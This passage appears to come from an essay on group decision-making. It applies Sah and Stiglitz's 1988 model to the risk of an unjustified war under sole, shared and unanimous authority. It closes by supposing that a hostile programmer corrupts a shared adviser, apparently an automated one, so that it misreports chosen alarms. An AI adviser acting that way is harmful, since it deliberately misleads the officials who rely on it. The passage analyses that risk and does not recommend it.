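The formulas cover only honest mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz assume in their 1988 paper that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Suppose each official has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wanting an unjustified war. Under sole authority, one such official is enough to start it. With three authorised holders, the chance that at least one wants it is about 0.3%. A unanimous council would need three such officials, but it also lets a single saboteur block a warranted release. If a hostile programmer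 corrupted the shared adviser, the 2% would be a poor measure of the danger, because the programmer could choose which alarm the adviser got wrong.
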